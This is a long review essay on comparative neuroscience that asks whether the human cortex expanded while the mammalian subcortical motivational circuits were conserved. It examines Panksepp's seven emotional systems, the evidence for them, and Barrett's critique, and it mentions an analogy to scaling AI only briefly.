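# Conserved emotional systems and the expanded human cortex: did evolution scale cognition and leave motivation alone?

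## The claim, and the brain regions and measures behind it

Mammals share a set of brain structures, mostly beneath the cerebral cortex, that take part in feeding, defence, attack, mating, parental care and other behaviour needed for survival and reproduction. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, varies much more in size between species and is very large in humans. Some neuroscientists, and more recently a few writers on artificial intelligence, interpret this contrast to mean that evolution generally scaled up cognition and left what mammals want more or less unchanged.

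That reading bundles together three claims.

1. Human cognition grew mainly through enlargement of the cortex.
2. Motivational circuits, meaning the circuits that set what an animal pursues or avoids, stayed largely as they were in earlier mammals.
3. Artificial systems that learn through training should show the same asymmetry when their builders scale them up, gaining ability while their aims stay put.

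Each claim needs its own evidence. A bigger cortex does not prove that the circuits beneath it stayed the same. Even if both biological claims are right, the claim about AI is an analogy that only evidence from trained systems can confirm.

Brain size alone does not settle the matter either. Human brains average 1,350 to 1,400 g, while the largest great ape brains do not exceed 500 to 600 g, according to Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. But gorillas and oxen have brains of similar weight and behave very differently, and crows and their relatives show sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 g. Mahon's review gives some support to the idea that the cortex was enlarged rather than redesigned. Its main excitatory neurons have similar types, electrical properties and circuits across marsupial and placental mammals,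 though in humans, as in most large-brained species, they have longer branches and more contact points.

### The regions

Sensory and motor areas of the cortex are involved in perceiving the outside world and acting on it. Association cortex, which covers much of the prefrontal, parietal and temporal regions, is less tied to any one sense and takes part in abstract thought, including thought not prompted by outside events. *Genetic and phylogenetic uncoupling of structure and function in human transmodal cortex* draws this contrast and calls the cortex least tied to one sense "transmodal". People who credit human cognition to a larger cortex usually mean association cortex, and they have some reason to. *Evolution of cortical geometry and its link to function, behaviour and ecology* reconstructs how primary sensory areas shrank relative to the regions between them along the lineage leading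 to humans.

The hypothalamus, a small region beneath the cortex at the base of the brain, turns the state of the body into drives. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) lists temperature, sleep, thirst, energy balance, and sexual and parental behaviour among the things the hypothalamus regulates. The periaqueductal grey, a sleeve of tissue around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, produces defensive behaviour. Its upper columns are mainly involved in active defence and its lower outer column in freezing and pain relief, according to *The contribution of periaqueductal gray*.

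The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups inside each temporal lobe, helps an animal recognise threats. *Control of defensive behavior by the nucleus of Darkschewitsch GABAergic neurons* stresses that many regions generate and control defensive reactions, with the periaqueductal grey as a common output, so popular accounts go too far when they call the amygdala the brain's fear centre. The striatum, deep in the forebrain, helps select actions according to the reward they are likely to bring. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send it a chemical signal that tracks reward and energises pursuit. *Neuroimaging of human and non-human animal emotion and affect* (Zablocki-Thomas, Rogers and Bales, 2022) describes scans in which parts of the striatum become more active in mother rats while their pups suckle and in people looking at a picture of someone they love.

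The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp sorted the circuits running through these regions into seven emotional systems. "Motivational circuit" is the more neutral term because it doesn't imply that the circuit also produces a feeling.

### Homology, and five senses of "conserved"

Structures in two species are homologous when both descend from the same structure in a common ancestor, whatever they look like or do now. The anatomist Richard Owen had the core of the idea before Darwin, defining a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) use the noses of elephants and whales as their example in *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*. They apply the same reasoning to the pretectum, a small forebrain region next to the midbrain. They count it as the same part even if it matures into more cell clusters in mammals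 than in birds, because it grows from the same position in the embryonic plan under the control of similar developmental genes.

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers must infer the ancestral brain largely from living species, and different criteria can lead to different conclusions. *On the hodological criterion for homology* (Faunes, Botelho and colleagues, 2015) describes a long dispute over the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large structure in the forebrain of birds and reptiles. Its sensory connections suggested a match with mammalian cortex. Other researchers then concluded from patterns of gene activity in the embryo that it matched the amygdala and its neighbours, until further gene data revived the case for cortex. Faunes and colleagues would use connections to settle the question, at least for structures of that size, while Puelles and Garcia-Calero rely mainly on embryonic position.

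Homology is therefore a weaker finding than it sounds, and "conserved", the word that usually accompanies it, can mean at least five things:

- Presence: both species have the part.
- Cell types: the part contains matching kinds of neuron, which researchers usually judge by the genes active in them.
- Wiring: those neurons connect to the same places.
- Function: stimulating the part produces the same behaviour.
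- Settings: the same events trigger the circuit, with the same strength and the same priority over other drives.

In practice, one of these can change while another stays the same. Faunes and colleagues cite neurons with similar connections, chemistry and function that differ in shape and ion channel density, and behaviours that persisted even though their underlying circuits changed. The settings matter most for the claim about motivation, but they are also the hardest to determine from a brain slice. Two animals with identical hunger circuits can still want food at very different times and accept very different amounts of effort or risk to get it.

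### Hunger in a hibernating squirrel

In mice, hunger depends heavily on AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus named after a peptide they release. An empty stomach secretes the hormone ghrelin, which activates these neurons. They then inhibit satiety neurons in a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus (*Hypothalamic regulation of sepsis-associated anorexia*). When experimenters activate AgRP neurons artificially, mice that have already eaten their fill start to eat voraciously (*AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice*). The mice will also perform learned actions to get food, and the same neurons modulate the dopamine system (*What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?*).

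Humans have AgRP neurons too. Tadross and colleagues found one main cluster of them, which matched the mouse cluster and expressed the ghrelin receptor. But in *Transcriptome profiling of human hypothalamic agouti-related protein and proopiomelanocortin neurons*, Takács, Skrapits and colleagues (2026) report that many genes, especially those for receptors, have markedly different expression patterns in humans than in rodents.

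The thirteen-lined ground squirrel shows how much a drive can change while the circuit stays in place. It hibernates for five to seven months without stored food, warming up for about a day every two or three weeks. Mohr, Dai Pra and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothalamic hormone deficiency enables physiological anorexia in ground squirrels during hibernation*, offered the animals food during these warm spells. The squirrels ate 2.4 g a day, compared with 14.0 g in summer, although they had lost about half their body weight by the end of the season.

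Ghrelin levels in the hibernating squirrels' blood were no lower than in summer, so a shortage of ghrelin did not explain their low appetite. When Mohr and colleagues injected more, the food active squirrels ate over two hours rose from 0.3 g to 2.3 g, a response similar in size to that of mice and rats. In hibernating squirrels it rose from 0.2 g to 0.4 g, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their ghrelin receptors were still present and working. But thyroid hormone in the hypothalamus had fallen by more than half, and when the researchers infused it there during a warm spell, the squirrels ate more.

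Gene sequencing of the squirrel's arcuate nucleus found the same populations of neurons as in a mouse, including AgRP neurons. The evidence that the wiring is also shared is indirect. Thyroid hormone restored feeding, which would be unlikely if the pathway from the hypothalamus to eating were missing. Ghrelin has the same effect as in a mouse, but only in summer. The squirrel differs only in how readily these triggers make it eat. Even months of starvation, which should be the strongest trigger, barely prompt it to eat.

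The distinction between function and settings is blurred here, because a researcher who ran the ghrelin test only in January would have concluded that function had changed too. Activating the AgRP neurons directly, as in the mouse experiments, would be a cleaner test. Still, the squirrel makes it hard to infer a shared appetite from a shared circuit. A change in one hormone was enough to turn hunger down and back up without rebuilding the circuit, and that kind of adjustment could have evolved in any lineage.

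### Allometry

Larger brains have larger parts, so the fact that a region is bigger in humans than in mice or apes is not yet interesting. Allometry, the study of how one part's size changes with the size of the whole across species, supplies the comparison. Its usual form is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log V = log a + b log B

Here V is the volume of a region, B is the volume of the brain, the constant *a* sets the height of the line, and *b* is its slope. Without logarithms, the relation is V = aB^b. If *b* is above 1, the region's share of the brain grows as brains get larger. If *b* equals 1, its share stays the same. If *b* is between 0 and 1, the region still grows, but its share falls.

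In an invented example, a small species has a 100 cm³ brain containing a 2 cm³ region that follows a slope of 2/3. In base-10 logarithms, log a = log 2 − 2/3 × log 100 = 0.301 − 1.333 = −1.032. For a relative with an 800 cm³ brain, log V = −1.032 + 2/3 × 2.903 = 0.903, which gives 8 cm³. The region is four times as large, but its share of the brain has fallen from 2% to 1%. A second region that starts at 50 cm³ and follows a slope of 1.1 would grow to about 492 cm³, and its share would rise from 50% to 62%.

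Both regions in this example sit exactly on their lines, so neither has changed in an unusual way. A departure from the line would be evidence of a special change, for instance if the first region measured 12 cm³ where the formula predicts 8. Saying that the regions beneath the cortex were "left alone" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that they kept their absolute size, that they grew just as much as the line predicts for a brain that large, or only that they grew less than the brain as a whole. Some published comparisons measure the last of these. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* reports low expansion in subcortical areas between chimpanzee and human, but a score of 1 on its scale means growth in proportion to the whole brain, so a region can score below 1 and still have grown.

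The ambiguity also affects the cortex. Mahon notes that the human frontal cortex is larger than an ape's in absolute terms, but does not seem to differ significantly from what one would expect of a great ape with a human-sized brain. This suggests that the frontal lobe grew along with the rest of the brain. It counts against the claim about cognition only if that claim requires extra frontal growth, rather than just a lot of cortex.

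The choice of slope can also change the results, as the older comparison of brain size with body size shows. Small mammals have relatively large brains (up to 10% of body mass in shrews and small rodents, about 2% in humans), so researchers calculate an encephalization quotient by dividing a species' brain size by the size expected for its body. Published slopes for that expectation run from about 0.55 to 0.8. For an animal ten times heavier than the reference species, the lower slope predicts a brain 3.5 times as large and the higher one a brain 6.3 times as large, so the same animal's quotient can differ almost twofold. Humans have the highest quotient, at 6 to 7 with the cat as reference. But capuchin monkeys score above chimpanzees, and few primatologists would accept that as a ranking of their minds.

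### The triune brain

This can sound like an older and very popular theory. From the 1960s, the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean described the human brain as three brains in one: a reptilian brain for basic behaviour, an early mammalian brain (the limbic system) for emotion, and a late mammalian brain (the neocortex) for reasoning. He likened them to three linked biological computers, each with its own intelligence and memory. Carl Sagan helped spread the idea, according to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*.

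Neuroscientists who study brain evolution have since rejected the triune brain model. In *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*, Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) argue that all vertebrates share the same basic neural regions, which differ in proportion and extent, so no lineage evolved by adding a new brain on top of an old one. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the supposedly reptilian basal ganglia, which include the striatum, already occur in the earliest jawed fish. Steffen and colleagues also reject the idea of semi-independent brains, because emotional responses involve the cortex and brainstem as well as the limbic system, and the hippocampus, though classed as limbic, is chiefly a memory structure.

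David Hain, Tatiana Gallego-Flores and colleagues used single-cell methods to profile more than 280,000 cells from the brain of the Australian bearded dragon, a lizard, and sorted its neurons into 233 types, according to the Max Planck Society's *Dragons and brain evolution*. They then compared these with mouse data and found that most brain areas contain both neuron types that the two animals share and types specific to one lineage. They concluded in *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022) that the brain can't be simply divided into ancestral and novel areas. The lizard and mouse lineages have been evolving for equally long since their common ancestor, so neither animal's brain is a preserved version of the ancestor's.

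The claim about cortex and motivation does not depend on MacLean's layers. It concerns how much each part of the brain changed after the lineages split, and parts of equal age can change at unequal rates, as when an elephant's trunk outgrew the rest of its face. The claim also does not require the cortex and the hypothalamus to work separately. Steffen and colleagues also argue that the brain has no purely emotional circuits, and this objection is harder to answer. If they are right, there may be no self-contained motivational machinery for evolution to have left alone.

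The dragon data raise a related difficulty. In the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, the neurons that diverged most between lizard and mouse were those connected to the regions that had also diverged most. The thalamus is not a motivational circuit in the sense used here, but its divergence shows that a region beneath the cortex can change along with it.

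## Panksepp's case for seven emotional systems shared by all mammals

Jaak Panksepp, an Estonian-born American neuroscientist, spent his career arguing that the brain contains dedicated emotional circuits, which Steffen and colleagues deny. While working in a mental hospital as a psychology student, he decided that better treatment required a much deeper understanding of emotion, and that nobody could do the necessary brain research on people. He turned to animals, and in the early 1990s he coined the term "affective neuroscience" for the field, according to Davis and Montag's *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* (2019).

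In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp (2011) argued that all mammals share at least seven circuits, concentrated beneath the cortex, that generate both an emotional behaviour and the accompanying raw feeling. He attributed the large differences in intelligence between species to the growth of higher brain regions. Together, these claims come close to the view that evolution scaled up cognition and left motivation alone, so it matters how much his experiments established.

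### Three levels of processing

Panksepp divided emotional life into three levels. Primary processes are unlearned responses, such as a child's anger or its panic when it loses its parents in a crowd. Secondary processes attach those responses to new things through conditioning and memory. Tertiary processes are thoughts and deliberations about one's feelings, and they depend on the cortex.

Davis and Montag give the example of someone who disturbs a hornets' nest. The fear and flight that the stings trigger before any thought are a primary process. Remembering what the nest looked like and being warier on the next walk is a secondary process. Deciding to have the garden checked for nests every spring would be a tertiary process.

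In an adult the levels are hard to separate. Panksepp held that the lower levels shape the higher ones during development, and that the higher ones later gain some control over the lower. For example, a person can prolong anger by brooding on it or reduce it by thinking of something else. Panksepp suspected that jealousy, shame and guilt are tertiary mixtures of the basic emotions with learning and thought, and he considered them nearly impossible to study in animals.

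This is also why he wrote the names of his systems in capitals. Ordinary words such as "anger" and "grief" describe the state of a whole person, with all three levels at work. Applying them to a circuit in the midbrain would attribute to a part what belongs to the whole, a mistake philosophers call the mereological fallacy. He therefore used RAGE for a particular network beneath the cortex and left "rage" with its everyday meaning.

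### Finding a system with an electrode

In the central experiment, the experimenter implants a fine electrode at a chosen site in an animal's brain and, once the animal has recovered, passes a weak current through the electrode. If an untrained animal begins to attack, flee or explore, and stops when the current stops, the site belongs to a circuit that can produce that behaviour without learning.

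The experimenter then tests whether the animal seeks or avoids the stimulation. In one version, the animal can press a lever to switch the current on. In another, the experimenter switches it on and the animal can press the lever to switch it off. In a third, the experimenter stimulates the animal in only one part of its cage and later checks whether it goes back there or stays away. The stimulation counts as rewarding if the animal will work to start it, and as punishing if the animal will work to stop it.

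Similar behaviour can come from different motives. For his dissertation, Panksepp stimulated rats' brains and produced both an agitated attack on another rat and a quiet, predatory bite aimed at a mouse. Both could be classed as aggression, but the rats worked to turn off the current that produced the agitated attack and to turn on the current that produced the quiet bite. Later work assigned the agitated attack to RAGE and the quiet bite to SEEKING, the system for exploring and pursuing.

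The method goes back to 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever, in some cases hundreds of times an hour, to send current into the septal area and certain other parts of their own brains. José Delgado, Warren Roberts and Neal Miller reported the opposite effect in cats, which learned to escape stimulation at other sites. Neither team needed food, water or an external shock to train the animals.

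Panksepp also argued that the simplest assumption is that rats experience rewards and punishments, because people do and nobody has shown that these typically work on people unconsciously. Joseph LeDoux and Lisa Feldman Barrett reject this inference. The claim about motivation doesn't depend on it, though, because a rat that keeps pressing the lever is pursuing something whether or not it feels anything.

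Experimenters can also test which parts of a circuit depend on others. Davis and Montag describe classic work in which Fernandez de Molina and Hunsperger evoked angry attack in cats by stimulating the amygdala, the medial hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey, and then destroyed one level at a time. Stimulating the amygdala no longer evoked attack once either of the lower regions was destroyed. Stimulating the hypothalamus still evoked it without the amygdala, but not without the periaqueductal grey. Stimulating the periaqueductal grey evoked it without either of the other regions. Cats with small lesions in the "hissing zone" of the periaqueductal grey no longer hissed at a dog or attacked it.

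Panksepp made a related argument from the amount of current needed to evoke reward and punishment. If the cortex created feelings from signals sent by lower regions, he argued, reward and punishment should be easiest to evoke by stimulating the cortex. But the lowest regions need the least current, and he knew of no coherent body of evidence that stimulating specific parts of the neocortex in animals produces strong reward or punishment. This is good evidence that the lower regions can drive motivated behaviour, but weaker evidence about where feelings arise. An electrode excites passing nerve fibres as well as nearby cells, and pathways that spread widely in the forebrain run close together in the midbrain, where a small current can reach a large share of them.

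### The seven systems

Panksepp did not count every circuit that produces behaviour as an emotional system. His criteria run roughly as follows:

- A few events activate it without prior learning.
- It produces a characteristic but flexible pattern of action, together with changes in the heart, gut and other organs.
- The arousal outlasts the event that set it off.
- It affects which sensations get through to the rest of the brain, and it guides learning.
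- Higher regions come to regulate it as the animal matures.
- Its activity feels good or bad.

He admitted that researchers had not studied the third criterion well, and he called part of the fourth speculative.

Seven systems met Panksepp's criteria. The sites, chemicals and behaviours in the table follow his 1998 book *Affective Neuroscience*, and the last column follows his *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*. The ventral tegmental area is the part of the midbrain that supplies dopamine to the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. The preoptic area is at the front of the hypothalamus, and the bed nucleus (short for bed nucleus of the stria terminalis) is closely related to the amygdala.

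| System | Core sites | Main transmitters and peptides | Behaviour | Animals work to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Ventral tegmental area, nucleus accumbens, lateral hypothalamus | Dopamine, glutamate, opioids, neurotensin | Sniffing, exploring, pursuing | Start it |
| RAGE | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, periaqueductal grey | Substance P, acetylcholine, glutamate | Threat and angry attack | Stop it |
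| FEAR | Central and lateral amygdala, medial hypothalamus, dorsal periaqueductal grey | Glutamate, corticotropin-releasing factor, cholecystokinin | Freezing, flight | Stop it |
| LUST | Preoptic area, ventromedial hypothalamus, bed nucleus, periaqueductal grey | Sex steroids, vasopressin, oxytocin | Courtship, mating | Start it |
| CARE | Preoptic area, bed nucleus, ventral tegmental area, anterior cingulate cortex | Oxytocin, prolactin, dopamine, opioids | Tending and retrieving young | Start it |
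| PANIC/GRIEF | Periaqueductal grey, dorsomedial thalamus, preoptic area, bed nucleus, anterior cingulate cortex | Glutamate and corticotropin-releasing factor increase it; opioids, oxytocin and prolactin reduce it | Crying when separated | Stop it |
| PLAY | Parafascicular and dorsomedial thalamus, periaqueductal grey | Opioids, glutamate, acetylcholine | Chasing, pouncing, pinning | Start it |

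The systems overlap a good deal. Most rows include the periaqueductal grey, and more than half include glutamate, the brain's most common excitatory transmitter, so neither is enough to identify a system. The systems are also mostly, but not entirely, subcortical. Two rows include the anterior cingulate, which is part of the cortex, and *The neurobiology of play* cites a summary that puts the frontal cortex and striatum in the core circuit for rat play.

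### Separation cries and opioids

The evidence for PANIC/GRIEF began with an analogy between opiate withdrawal and the distress of a broken relationship. Panksepp noticed that both involve crying, anxiety and low mood. Scientists had discovered in the early 1970s that the brain makes its own opioids, and he proposed that social bonds work somewhat like an addiction to them. If so, a small dose of morphine should quiet a young animal that has lost its mother, and naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, should make it cry more.

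Herman and Panksepp (1978), in *Effects of Morphine and Naloxone on Separation Distress and Approach Attachment*, tested this in guinea pigs, which are born with nearly mature nervous systems. They injected each infant with salt water on some days and the drugs on others. Half an hour after each injection, they left the infant alone for 15 minutes in a soundproofed box while an observer counted its cries. The observer also counted how many marked squares the infant crossed on the floor, to tell a comforted animal from a sedated one.

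In 20 infant animals, morphine at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 mg/kg reduced crying by 35, 61 and 75%, respectively. In another 23, a dose of 5 mg/kg reduced it to about 6% of its usual level. The higher doses also made the animals move less, so sedation may explain part of that drop. The lower doses had no reliable effect on movement, but those infants crossed only about two squares per session even without morphine, so a decline would have been hard to detect. Herman and Panksepp wanted the low doses tested again with a more sensitive measure.

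Naloxone had a less clear effect. Infants cried 157 times a minute on salt water and 165 times on naloxone, a difference that could be due to chance. Herman and Panksepp thought the infants were already crying about as fast as they could, so they tested nine adults, which cried less to begin with. Their rate rose 52% on naloxone, from 50 to 76 cries a minute.

In a second experiment they put 20 older juveniles in the box, half with their mother in a small cage in the corner and half with an empty cage. Without drugs, the first group spent 71% of the ten minutes next to the cage and the second group 23%. The mother's presence reduced crying by about 28% even though the young could not touch her. Morphine at 2.5 mg/kg made them spend less time beside her, as if the drug had supplied some of what she normally provides. On the addiction analogy, naloxone should have made them stay closer, but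 it did not.

Opiates also calm many other animals. Panksepp and colleagues (1978), in *The biology of social attachments*, found that low doses greatly reduced crying in isolated puppies without grossly disturbing their behaviour. *State-dependent μ-opioid modulation of social motivation* reports the same effect in rat pups, chicks and infant rhesus monkeys. Company normally quietened the rat pups' crying, but an opioid blocker abolished that effect. Chicks are birds, so either the mechanism is older than mammals or birds evolved something similar separately.

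The cries also seem to be a response to the lack of company in particular. When researchers offered 24 isolated puppies food, toys, another dog or a person, human contact quieted them most and food least (*Alleviation of separation distress in 3 breeds of young dogs*, 1977).

It is less certain that opioids are the specific chemical of attachment. Panksepp, Bean and Bishop (1980), in *Opioid blockade and social comfort in chicks*, found that naloxone increased crying more in grouped chicks than in solitary ones, which fits the idea that it removes the comfort of company. But drugs that block serotonin and acetylcholine receptors had similar effects. Opioids are clearly part of the system, and several other transmitters probably are too.

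### Play, tickling and the periaqueductal grey

When young rats wrestle, they pounce at each other's necks, pin each other down, and give short calls at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear. In unpleasant situations they give longer calls at about 22 kHz. Panksepp reported that wherever stimulation of a rat's brain produced the 50 kHz calls, the rat would also work to stimulate itself through that electrode. Experimenters can therefore use these calls as a sign of reward, without needing a lever for the rat to press.

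Tickling a rat can bring on the same calls. In a typical session, described in *Ultrasonic vocalisations in the Flinders Sensitive Line rat*, the rat spends 15 seconds each settling in, playing with the experimenter's hand, resting, and being tickled. At the end of the tickling, the experimenter tries to pin the rat and tickle its belly. Control rats get only a light touch on the back. The systematic review *Rat tickling* notes that tickling increases dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, and that it reduced the stress of handling in five of six experiments. But the stress hormone corticosterone did not change in any of the experiments that measured it.

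Rats don't seem to need much play experience to enjoy tickling. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats reared with less opportunity to play responded to tickling as positively as normally reared rats, although individuals varied a lot. Rats whose cortex is removed early in life also continue to play, so researchers looked for the mechanism below the cortex. Davis and Montag report that small lesions in the parafascicular region of the thalamus reduced pinning by 73% and made rats less inclined to start playing.

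The best recent evidence on play points to the periaqueductal grey. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat*, Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023) silenced this region in four rats with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons. The rats called less when tickled and were less willing to chase the experimenter's hand. Vigorous belly tickling still drew some calls, so the rats had not lost the ability to vocalize.

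The team then recorded 85 neurons in the region in five freely moving rats. Sixteen responded strongly both when the rat chased a hand and when it was tickled on its back, and these clustered in the lateral column. The two activities have few movements or sensations in common, so the neurons probably have something to do with playfulness itself. They fired before and during the calls, and they responded less when the experimenters tickled the rats on a high platform under bright light, which makes rats anxious and less inclined to play.

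Finally, Gloveli and colleagues used light to switch off the lateral column while rats played with each other. The rats played less while the light was on, but the test used only three rats, and the overall comparison of the groups over time was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The earlier steps make the result more believable than it would be alone.

In *Social play behavior is driven by glycine-dependent mechanisms*, Dvorzhak, Brecht and Schmitz (2024), from the same group of Berlin laboratories, found that muscimol in the periaqueductal grey almost abolished wrestling between rats without affecting how far they ran in an open arena. Play had fully recovered by the next day. They also asked why adult rats mostly stop playing. In slices of the region, neurons from juveniles fired about 1.4 times a second and those from adults 0.4 times, and release of the transmitter glycine had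 nearly disappeared with age. Injecting glycine into the periaqueductal grey of young rats, together with a drug that slows its removal, increased play up to threefold. Raising glycine also reversed the decline in older animals.

As with hunger in the ground squirrel, the circuit for play apparently stays in place while its setting changes, in this case over an animal's lifetime. Playfulness also differs between species. Dvorzhak and colleagues started with mice, but the juveniles hardly wrestled, although they sniffed each other as much as rats did. Mice also have a periaqueductal grey, so either they lack part of the PLAY system or they have it and rarely use it. Both possibilities weaken the claim that all mammals share PLAY, at least if sharing it means being playful.

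### Stimulation of the human brain

People can report what they feel, so they offer the most direct check on Panksepp's interpretation of animal behaviour. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in patients' brains to locate epileptic seizures or treat movement disorders. Panksepp wrote that stimulating the human periaqueductal grey arouses intense feelings that fade quickly when the current stops, and that patients' descriptions generally match the behaviour seen in animals. He summarised this older work without giving patient numbers.

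The human case closest to the animal experiments only partly supports Panksepp's view. In *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*, Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022) stimulated a site near the ventromedial hypothalamus in a single patient who had electrodes in 170 brain regions. Stimulating this area in animals provokes attack, but the patient felt profound shame, sadness and fear, and no anger. The effect varied with the strength of the current, and the team used sham stimulation to check that it was real.

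This supports Panksepp's view that stimulating a region deep beneath the cortex can produce strong emotion. Two details fit his scheme badly, since he would have predicted anger and he classed shame as a tertiary emotion. The current may have affected areas beyond the hypothalamus, because single pulses there evoked responses in the amygdala, hippocampus, insula and several parts of the frontal cortex. Or the electrode may have missed the human counterpart of the attack area by a few millimetres. With only one patient, there is no way to choose between these explanations.

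In a larger study, Neudorfer and colleagues catalogued 627 responses to stimulation around the hypothalamus in 58 patients and found mostly bodily effects. The most common were a racing heart (30.9%) and a feeling of warmth (24.6%), and the others included fear.

People can laugh or cry without feeling mirth or sadness. Seizures that start in the hypothalamus can cause both behaviours, and *Affect before diagnosis* notes that patients occasionally report real mirth or sadness with them, which implies that many do not. Stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a movement-related region that surgeons target in Parkinson's disease, has produced laughter with mirth but crying without sadness. An animal that cries under stimulation might likewise feel nothing, which is why the lever test matters so much to Panksepp's argument.

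He also wrote that strong emotions in humans arise only from stimulation of ancient brain regions. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who mapped the cortex of awake patients, remarked that electrical stimulation could awaken neither anger nor joy (quoted in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*). Later surgeons found exceptions in the cortex. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that stimulating the front part of the anterior cingulate made patients laugh, and that half of them also felt pleasure. One young woman described "a sweet shiver" and a pleasant sense of floating when doctors stimulated her anterior insula (*Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*).

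*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* reports what 63 people felt during stimulation of 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and a neighbouring region. Neudorfer and colleagues catalogued responses from almost as many patients for the area around the hypothalamus, but the most common responses were bodily. The fuller account of emotions from the hypothalamus, including shame and sadness, comes from one person.

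### What Panksepp left open

Panksepp described the systems as homologous but expected them never to be identical in any two species, and he did not claim that a rat's fear is the same as a person's. He wrote that an experimenter can use the lever test to learn whether a state is good or bad, and perhaps to distinguish some kinds of good from others, but not to learn precisely what the state is like. He also thought reflective emotion differs a great deal between species because the cortex does.

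Panksepp expected "many differences in the types, durations and intensities of emotional feelings" among species, which may surprise anyone who cites him as evidence that motivation did not change. He claimed that the emotional systems' parts, rough layout and general function are conserved, but his theory allows the duration and intensity of feelings to vary.

The number seven is provisional too. In 1982 Panksepp listed four systems: Expectancy, Rage, Fear and Panic. By 1998 he had renamed Expectancy SEEKING and added LUST, CARE and PLAY. He considered adding social dominance but judged the evidence insufficient and treated dominance as acquired. Yet he, Jalowiec and colleagues had found that drugs acting on opioid receptors alter dominance. *Opiates and play dominance in juvenile rats* reported that naloxone made dominant rats more submissive in play. He also left out hunger and thirst,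 which he classed as homeostatic feelings tied to the state of the body, and disgust and pain, which he classed as sensory. All of these affect what an animal pursues or avoids, so a complete list of motivational circuits would be longer than his.

The list of systems might also turn out to be shorter. The sites for all four rewarding systems lie along the medial forebrain bundle, a large tract that runs between the midbrain and the forebrain. A rat that presses a lever for current at a LUST site might therefore be doing so because the current activates SEEKING, whose fibres pass through the same spot. Rats can learn to tell stimulation of the hypothalamus from stimulation of the septal area, so there is more than one kind of reward. But Davis and Montag, who are sympathetic to the theory, concede that it will take much more research to establish how many distinct feelings there are.

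## Whether emotions need the cortex: Barrett and LeDoux against Panksepp

Panksepp's best-known opponents accept that a current in a rat's midbrain can make the rat attack, flee or press a lever, but they deny that the circuit responsible is a circuit for anger or fear. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett holds that people assemble such emotions from general bodily feelings and learned concepts, so no animal has a circuit for fear. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux accepts that mammals share circuits for dealing with danger, but argues that conscious fear depends on the cortex.

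Either view would undo the claim that all mammals feel the same basic emotions. But the idea that evolution left motivation alone is about drives, and mammals could have much the same drives even if they differ in what they feel.

### Barrett: no circuit for fear

Barrett (2006), in *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?*, asked whether anger, sadness and fear are natural kinds, groupings that exist whether or not anyone perceives them. Fear could qualify if every instance came with a recognisable pattern in the face, body and behaviour, or if its instances looked different but had the same cause, such as a dedicated circuit. Barrett found the evidence for both criteria weak.

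In pooled studies, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating did not fully distinguish anger, fear, sadness, disgust and happiness. Heart rate responses were slightly larger in fear than in sadness (effect size 0.15), and diastolic blood pressure was higher in anger than in fear (0.43). But the results varied so much between studies that the averages mean little.

Behaviour varies within a single emotion too. A rat that detects a distant predator continues its usual activities, though it may time its movements to avoid notice. It freezes as the predator approaches, and jumps, flees or fights back when the predator strikes. People would call all of these responses fear. The word "attack" also covers several behaviours with different circuits, as Panksepp's own dissertation had suggested.

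Barrett also compared two reviews of human brain scans. Fear increased activity in the amygdala in 60% of the studies in one review and fewer than 40% in the other. For anger, one review found no consistent location, while the other found activity in part of the frontal cortex in more than 80% of studies. Barrett called these findings preliminary because the scanners of the time could not resolve small structures.

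Panksepp replied that Barrett had used the wrong instruments. In *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects* (2007), he pointed out that people in a scanner have to lie still, so they cannot sob, wrestle or lash out. Functional MRI also suits fast mental events better than slow moods, and it has trouble separating small circuits that overlap deep in the brain. He preferred PET, a slower kind of scan that lets people work themselves into a strong emotion beforehand. He wrote that most PET studies of strong emotion had found activity beneath the cortex, and that blood flow had fallen in many cortical regions. Barrett and her colleagues considered the two methods equally suitable. Panksepp's objection may explain why the scans did not show separate emotion circuits, but it is not evidence that such circuits exist.

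His argument from drugs is better. Benzodiazepines, sedatives such as diazepam, strongly reduce fear in animals but do much less for separation distress. Very low doses of opioids do the reverse. If animals inherited only one general capacity to feel bad, a drug that dulled it should relieve both states. Panksepp added that people and animals addicted to drugs easily tell the effects of opioids from those of cocaine, although both are pleasant. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that the brain provides only general good and bad feelings. They do not prove that the separate circuits are emotions, since freezing and crying could differ in chemistry without each having a distinct feeling behind it.

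Barrett, Lindquist and colleagues (2007) set out Barrett's conceptual act model in *Of Mice and Men*. In this model, people and other mammals share "core affect", a state that is more or less pleasant and more or less aroused. The brain uses what a person knows about emotions to categorise core affect as it changes, and this produces an experience of anger or fear. Barrett and colleagues compare this with how people see colour. Light comes in a continuous range of wavelengths, but people see bands of red, yellow and green, partly because they have learned categories for them.

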